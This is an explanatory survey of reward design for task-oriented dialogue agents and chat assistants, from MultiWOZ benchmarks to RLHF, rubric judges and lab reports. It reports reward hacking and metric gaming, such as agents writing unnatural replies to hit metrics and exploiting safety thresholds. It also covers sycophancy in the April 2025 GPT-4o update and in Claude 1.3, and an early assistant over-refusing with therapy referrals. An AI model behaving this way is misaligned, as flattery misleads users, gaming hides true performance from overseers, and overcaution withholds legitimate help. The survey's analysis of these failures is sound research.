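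Nekvinda and Dušek also measured variety, which the standard scores don't measure. The human clerks used 25,212 different three-word sequences in the test dialogues, while HDNO, an agent trained with reinforcement learning, used 315. The three systems trained this way had the least varied output of the 13, and one of them, LAVA, also had the highest Success rate, at 93.5%. An agent can evidently do very well on this benchmark with a small stock of phrases. BLEU does little to prevent that, since it compares each reply with only one human answer.

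### Testing with simulated users

A simulated user can react to what the agent says, unlike the recordings. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is MultiWOZ a Solved Task?*, trained a language model to play the tourist. The model starts with a list of goals, removes each one as the conversation deals with it, and stops when the list is empty. They tested three agents against both the recordings and the simulator.

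| Agent | Inform, recorded users | Success, recorded users | Inform, simulated users | Success, simulated users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UBAR | 91.9 | 82.8 | 95.1 | 92.0 |
| PPTOD | 92.0 | 79.9 | 91.5 | 86.2 |
| MTTOD | 94.3 | 85.4 | 94.0 | 91.0 |

Success rose for all three, by 5.6 to 9.2 points, so testing on fixed recordings had understated what the agents could do. UBAR also overtook MTTOD, but only by about one point, which could easily be chance in a test of 1,000 dialogues.

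Cheng and colleagues then trained MTTOD and the simulator together with reinforcement learning, using task success as the reward. Inform rose to 98.0% and Success to 97.1%, but automatic measures of fluency and coherence got worse. One reply gave a restaurant's postcode as "cote is cb21uf", which contains the name and code required by the metric but is unnatural English. The agent and the simulator had also adapted to each other during training, so a high score with this simulator may not carry over to real tourists. Adding the fluency or coherence measure to the reward helped on some seeds, but on one seed Success fell to around 80%.

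Results from a 2019 competition suggest that this concern is justified. In *The Eighth Dialog System Technology Challenge*, Kim, Galley and colleagues (2019) report on twelve teams that built complete agents for MultiWOZ. A system with hand-written rules for choosing its actions won the test with simulated users, succeeding in 88.8% of dialogues. A different team won the test with crowd workers, using a fine-tuned GPT-2 that succeeded in only 68.3%. Kim and colleagues used the simulator to filter out the weakest entries before the human test, which seems reasonable as long as people make the final comparison.

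### Rewards that count completed requests

If a program can score a whole dialogue, it may also be able to score the steps, in which case nobody needs to learn a reward from rankings. Du, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding What Matters*, took this approach. Their reward rises while the agent is still writing, each time it correctly records one of the user's constraints or includes a requested detail. For the constraints, it is

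R<sub>u</sub> = (c / n) · e<sup>−α(n − c)/n</sup>,

where n is the number of constraints in the annotations, c is the number the agent has recorded correctly, and α sets the penalty for the missing ones. With α = 1, an agent that has recorded three of four constraints gets 0.58, and recording the last one raises this to 1. A similar formula covers the requested details. Training uses a variant of PPO with a KL penalty.

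Du and colleagues' larger agent reached a Combined Score of 111.5 on MultiWOZ 2.0, with an Inform rate of 96.1 and a Success rate of 92.4. They compare this with 106.5 for RewardMLE with Gumbel-softmax, but the two systems used different language models (Flan-T5 and BART), so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward. Their smaller agent scored 106.9, about the same as RewardMLE. Both of their agents had lower BLEU scores than RewardMLE, so their higher Combined Scores came from better task completion.

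Counting completed requests avoids having to divide a dialogue's score among its turns, but it requires detailed annotations and can only reward what the annotators marked. A learned reward needs only a score or ranking for each dialogue, so it could also be trained on human opinions of the whole conversation, as in Ramachandran and colleagues' small experiment with 40 dialogues.

Newer tests for service agents put more weight on what the agent does. In τ-bench, which the company Sierra released in 2024, a language model plays the customer of a shop or an airline, and the agent has to follow the company's rules while it looks up and changes records. A program then compares the final state of the database with the correct one. The agent can word its replies however it likes, but it earns nothing for confirming a booking that doesn't exist. The benchmark also repeats each task to measure how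 often the agent succeeds on every attempt. Its 2025 successor, τ²-bench, adds technical support for phones, where the agent has to explain some of the steps to the simulated customer, who carries them out.

The same database check can serve as a reward for reinforcement learning. This brings back the original difficulty of a single signal at the end of the dialogue. However, a pretrained language model can complete some of the tasks before this training starts, so it receives the reward much more often than an agent that began with random choices.

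## Preference rewards in general-purpose chat assistants

Chat assistants have depended on learned rewards much more than booking agents have, because there is no database to check whether advice is good or a poem is decent. The training methods of 2022 and 2023 are now dated, but they are better documented than most current ones.

### InstructGPT

For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, selected with a screening test, to write and rank replies. Most of the prompts came from customers trying out earlier versions of the model. Nearly half asked for a piece of text, and only 8.4% were chat. The reward model had 6 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest policy's 175 billion, because training a 175-billion-parameter reward model could be unstable. The researchers fitted it to pairs of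 replies from the contractors' rankings, then shifted its scores so that the contractors' own answers averaged zero. They trained the policy with PPO and a KL penalty.

Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples of good answers. They even preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. But InstructGPT was also trained to imitate the contractors' answers, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of preference training. InstructGPT's 73.4% win rate against a model trained only to imitate those answers is a better measure of that effect.

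InstructGPT also made up information about half as often as GPT-3 (21% versus 41%) on tasks where the answer had to come from the prompt. Training with PPO made it worse on some reading and translation tests, but mixing in ordinary pretraining updates reversed most of the decline.

The reward models transferred fairly well to new labellers. When Ouyang and colleagues trained them on four groups of labellers and tested them on a fifth, accuracy was 69.6%, against 72.4% for the groups in the training data. But all the groups came from the same small pool, so the test doesn't show how well the reward fits a broader population. The researchers also instructed labellers to put helpfulness first when ranking replies for the reward model, but truthfulness and harmlessness first when judging the finished policy.

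### Anthropic's weekly rounds

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) collected comparisons during live conversations. A crowdworker wrote a message, saw two replies and picked the one to continue with. Each conversation gave about four comparisons. In the helpfulness task, workers picked the more helpful reply. In the harmlessness task, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful reply, which was treated as the rejected one.

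| Source of the replies | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Initial language model | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Best-of-n with an early reward model, usually n = 16 | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Policies trained with reinforcement learning | 22,000 | 0 |

The team collected the data in the last row over about five weeks, replacing the reward model and policy roughly once a week. To test whether the newer data helped, the researchers trained one policy with 44,000 comparisons from the initial model and another with the same number drawn evenly from all three sources. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy. The final reward model was less accurate on newer data, probably because two good replies are harder to tell apart than a good one and a bad one. It got 74% of pairs right for the initial model's replies, 70% for the best-of-n replies and 67% for the trained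 policies' replies.

An earlier version of the assistant recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. A refusal or a referral was enough for a very high harmlessness score, while helpfulness was harder to learn, so training over-optimised harmlessness and neglected helpfulness. Workers also always continued the conversation with the more harmful reply, so the data contained few good answers to harmful requests after the first turn, and the reward model could learn what to avoid but not what a thoughtful refusal looks like. Bai and colleagues partly fixed the problem by training on more helpfulness prompts, and advised others to have workers choose the better reply.

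The reward models also tended to favor polished replies. On a separate test from 2021, their worst error was on a question about American presidential elections. One reply admitted not knowing the answer, and the other gave a confident explanation with the wrong number of electors. The reward model scored the second reply much higher. Researchers had written both replies, so neither resembled the training data. But the crowdworkers showed a similar tendency, often preferring replies with web links that didn't work, although their instructions told them to reward honesty.

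### Separate rewards in Llama 2-Chat

Meta collected 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2-Chat, more than eight times as many as Anthropic did. According to *Llama 2* (2023), annotators compared two replies rather than a longer list because this let them cover more varied prompts. Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, because a single model would have had to learn both when to help and when to refuse. The table shows both models' accuracy on Meta's test data.

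| Reward model | Safety comparisons | Helpfulness comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 64.5% | 56.2% |
| Helpfulness | 62.8% | 63.2% |

The safety model led on safety by less than two points overall, but by 4.4 points (94.3% against 89.9%) on pairs in which annotators had called one reply significantly better.

Policy training needs a single reward, so Meta used the safety score when a prompt was tagged as risky or the safety score was below 0.15, and the helpfulness score otherwise. On the test set, 89% of the replies below this threshold were unsafe, but the threshold caught only 55% of the unsafe replies. The rule also makes the reward jump at the threshold. On an untagged prompt, a reply with a safety score of 0.14 and a helpfulness score of 0.9 gets a reward of 0.14. If a slight rewording raises the safety score to 0.16, the reward becomes 0.9 (before Meta rescales the scores to balance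 them with the KL penalty). A policy can therefore gain a lot from replies that barely pass the safety threshold.

Meta trained five successive versions of Llama 2-Chat, collecting new comparisons between versions. It used rejection sampling for the first four and then introduced PPO. The third version was trained only on samples from the second and got worse at writing rhymes. Meta corrected this by training on the best samples from all earlier versions.

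In a human evaluation on about 4,000 prompts, the 70-billion-parameter model won 36% of comparisons with ChatGPT, tied 31.5% and lost 32.5%. The prompts included no coding or reasoning tasks, and in longer conversations the raters judged only the last reply.

### When a good reply spoils the conversation

All three assistants learned from rewards for single replies. A reply can look good and still make the rest of the conversation worse. If a user asks for "a hotel for Friday", a direct recommendation looks more useful than a question about the budget, but the question may prevent three rounds of unsuitable suggestions. In *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) argue that a rater can hardly know which reply is better without seeing how the user responds. They propose comparing finished conversations instead.

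The experiment used one language model as a teacher and another as a student with a preferred way of learning, such as discussion or practical work. Gemini Ultra replaced the human raters. For one policy, it compared two possible replies at a single turn and judged their likely effect on the lesson. For the others, it compared two whole lessons.

One of the whole-lesson methods fits the usual Bradley-Terry reward to the comparisons and uses a critic to estimate how each turn affects the final score. The other, MTPO, replaces the reward score with a preference model, which compares two lessons by the current policy and estimates the chance that the first is better. The policy learns to produce lessons that do well in these comparisons. In theory, training settles on a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. Such a policy exists even when preferences form cycles.

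The table shows how often Gemini Ultra preferred the first method's lessons to the second's. This version of MTPO generates its practice lessons with a mixture of the current and starting policies.

| Comparison | 770 million parameters | 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-lesson reward against single-reply reward | 54.8% | 82.0% |
| MTPO against whole-lesson reward | 71.2% | 86.1% |

A fairer comparison is with a policy whose single-reply labels come from continuing the lesson to its end from each reply and comparing the results. Against this policy, the whole-lesson reward still won 59.2% of the time, with a smaller model as judge. Shani and colleagues suggest that such labels go out of date as the policy changes. Because Gemini Ultra both supplied the training labels and judged the results in the table, the experiment shows that the methods can learn Gemini Ultra's preferences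 between lessons, but not that students would learn more.

A comparison of two whole conversations says nothing about which turn mattered, and *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025) considers such comparisons impractical to collect for long conversations in many cases. Later methods therefore try to work out the long-term value of one reply. *Regressing the Relative Future* (2024) picks a turn at random, samples two replies y and y′ to the conversation so far, s, and lets the current policy finish both conversations. A reward model scores the finished conversations R and R′, and the new policy is fitted so that

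log [π<sub>new</sub>(y | s) / π<sub>old</sub>(y | s)] − log [π<sub>new</sub>(y′ | s) / π<sub>old</sub>(y′ | s)] ≈ η(R − R′),

where η sets the size of the step. If the question about the budget leads to a score of 0.9 and the direct recommendation to 0.4, then with η = 1 the odds of asking rise by a factor of e<sup>0.5</sup>, or 1.65. *CollabLLM* (2025) also scores a reply by simulating the conversation that might follow.

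These simulations require a model of the user, and a policy can adapt to that model's quirks, as booking agents did. *DIAL* calls realistic simulators indispensable for this kind of training, but *Iterative Policy Optimization* avoids them by learning from logged conversations. It first trains a network to predict how well a conversation will turn out after a given reply, then uses the predictions as rewards for individual replies in GRPO.

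*MultiScale Contextual Bandits for Long Term Objectives* (2025) shows the danger of ignoring later turns, using five-turn conversations with simulated users such as a child and an expert. Policies that optimised each reply separately could make the whole conversation worse, because replies that were acceptable individually led to harmful content later. Adjusting the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness for each type of user, using a score for the whole conversation, gave the best results. Language models also simulated the users and assigned the scores in this study.

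### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. In response, OpenAI changed the model's system prompt by Sunday 27 April. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

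OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that reinforcement learning for ChatGPT combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The sycophantic update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

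A small change in weights can have this effect. Suppose an honest reply scores 1.0 on the main signal and 0.2 on the thumbs signal, and a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. With 20% of the weight on thumbs, the honest reply wins by 0.84 to 0.66. With 40%, the flattering reply wins by 0.72 to 0.68, even though neither reward model has become less accurate. OpenAI has not published the real weights.

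OpenAI's two accounts don't quite match on whether its use of thumbs data was new. The shorter one, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, describes thumbs data as a normal part of teaching its models and attributes the sycophancy to too much weight on short-term feedback. The longer one presents the thumbs signal as new in this update. In a comment reproduced in *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*, Ryan Lowe, one of the leaders of the InstructGPT project, took it to be the first such reward at OpenAI and called any use of thumbs-up data risky.

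OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update looked fine before release, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none of the launch tests measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released it. The user trial was a poor safeguard against sycophancy because its metrics included thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback. If people give flattery a thumbs-up, both the training signal and the trial results will favour it.

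OpenAI said afterwards that it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat personality, reliability and deception as possible reasons to block a launch, even when metrics look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and long-term user satisfaction. The focus on long-term satisfaction resembles the research on whole conversations, but OpenAI didn't explain how it would measure satisfaction or turn it into a reward.

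### Do people reward agreement?

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta for sycophancy, a known problem. When a user challenged a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%, with the largest drop in Llama 2.

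"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" tested whether human preference data encourages sycophancy. GPT-4 labeled 15,000 response pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data on 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's beliefs. A logistic regression on these features predicted the human choices 71.3% of the time, about as well as a 52-billion-parameter reward model. Agreement with the user was consistently among the strongest predictors. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to be preferred, and no feature changed that likelihood by more than about six percentage points.

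Sharma and colleagues found that people and reward models usually, but not reliably, preferred a truthful correction to a well-written reply that confirmed the user's mistake. Training against the reward model for Claude 2 increased some forms of sycophancy and reduced others. They also tested the same reward model after adding an explicit user request for truthful answers to the conversation. Best-of-n sampling then chose more truthful replies, so the reward model could detect at least some of the sycophancy that its ordinary scores did not penalise enough.

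Agreement isn't always a fault, since the user may be right. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) first separate cases by judging whether the user's claim is valid. They then measure how much more often the more agreeable reply is preferred than the less agreeable one.

| Preference data | All claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|
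| Anthropic's helpful and harmless data | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

In Anthropic's data, much of the preference for agreement occurs where agreement is right, but a reward model trained on these labels can still wrongly learn to reward agreement in general. Chatbot Arena's data show a stronger preference for agreement exactly where it does harm. Its voters judge replies to their own messages, so they resemble the people who press ChatGPT's thumbs buttons more than hired annotators do. The stronger preference therefore fits OpenAI's explanation, although choosing between two replies differs from giving one a thumbs-up. The annotators for Community Alignment came from five countries and took part in a study of differing values, so the question people think they are answering probably matters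 too.

Memory can add to inappropriate agreement after training. Across 14 models, placing a matching profile of the user just before the question raised such agreement by about seven percentage points.

### Reward models that reason in text

A generative reward model is a language model that writes an assessment before giving a verdict or score, whereas the reward models described so far output only a number. For the hotel request, it might note that the user needs parking, check each reply for it, and give the guesthouse reply 8 out of 10 and the city-centre reply 3. Writing the assessment takes more computation than outputting only a score, but it lets the model use more computation on difficult cases. The stated reasons may not be what determined the verdict.

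Developers can use an ordinary language model as the judge or train one for the task. One training method has the judge write an assessment of each pair of replies with a known preference, and rewards it when its verdict matches the label. The judge learns its reasoning through reinforcement learning, but the supervision is still a pairwise choice. DeepSeek's *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) extends this method to several replies. The model writes its own principles for the request, then criticises and scores each reply. Training rewards the model if the best reply gets the highest score. This reward uses the same information as the best-of-K loss.

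Combining several sampled assessments can make the verdict more reliable. If each assessment is right 70% of the time and the errors are independent, a majority of five is right 84% of the time. Errors that come from the model's own biases recur in every sample, so the real gain is smaller.

### Written rubrics

A rubric replaces the general question of which reply is better with a list of criteria. Experts or a language model write the list, often a separate one for each prompt, and a judge decides whether the reply meets each criterion. A common reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

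r = Σ<sub>i</sub> w<sub>i</sub>c<sub>i</sub> / Σ<sub>i</sub> w<sub>i</sub>,

where c<sub>i</sub> is 1 if the reply meets criterion i and 0 if it doesn't, and w<sub>i</sub> is the weight.

For the hotel request, the criteria could be a hotel in the north (weight 3), confirmed parking (3), a question about the number of nights (2) and no claim to have made a booking (2). A reply that meets every criterion except parking scores 0.7. Scoring a reply doesn't require a second one, so unlike a Bradley-Terry score, this score has a meaningful zero. But GRPO subtracts the group's average, so if every sampled reply scores 0.7, the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

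*Constitutional AI* (2022) used an earlier form of this idea. Anthropic kept human comparisons for helpfulness but had a language model judge harmlessness by written principles. That model still chose between two replies, and its choices trained an ordinary preference model. Modern rubrics can be used either to score replies individually or to compare them.

Rubrics make the standard visible, but they can also introduce bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues searched for values, such as empathy and social harmony, that were likely to make an AI judge reward sycophancy. They used GRPO to train a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on rubrics that either emphasised or suppressed 20 such values. After 1,000 steps, inappropriate agreement was about three percentage points higher with the rubrics that emphasised them. Randomly chosen values sometimes raised it and sometimes lowered it. The effect is modest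 and comes from values selected as likely to produce it, but it shows that replacing human votes with written criteria doesn't automatically remove sycophancy.

### What laboratories report

Technical reports on open-weight models show most clearly how developers combine these rewards. DeepSeek's paper on R1 (2025) describes automatic checks for reasoning tasks and learned rewards for general requests. DeepSeek trained the helpfulness reward model on 66,000 pairs of replies labelled by another DeepSeek model, and the safety reward model on replies judged separately as safe or unsafe. In the last stage of reinforcement learning, it used the preference rewards for only the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer use could lead the policy to exploit them.

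The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba, lists three sources of reward: rule-based checks, a language model that compares replies with a reference answer, and a reward model trained on human preferences for requests that have no reference answer. *Kimi K2* (2025), from Moonshot AI, describes using a version of the model itself to compare pairs of replies against written rubrics, and using results from checkable tasks to keep this judge accurate. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports using a generative reward model with a rubric for each general prompt.

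| Model | Tasks with a checkable answer | Open-ended requests |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Automatic checks | Reward model trained on pairs |
| Qwen3 | Automatic checks or a reference answer | Reward model trained on human preferences |
| Kimi K2 | Automatic checks | AI judge comparing pairs by rubric |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Automatic checks | Generative reward model with rubrics |

In these recipes, automatic checks now provide the reward for tasks where a program can recognise success, and the other methods cover the remaining tasks. Pairwise judgements remain common, but they may now come from a language model and train a judge rather than a scoring layer. None of the four reports presents a full Plackett-Luce loss as its main reward-learning method. *Skill-RM*'s narrow lead on RewardBench 2 suggests that generative judges haven't made scoring models obsolete.

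The companies behind the best-known assistants disclose much less. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) names human feedback, Constitutional AI and the training of character traits, but doesn't give the number of comparisons, the loss or the weight of each reward. OpenAI was unusually open about GPT-4o, but didn't say what the model's primary reward signal consisted of or whether any part of that signal was learned from pairs or rankings.
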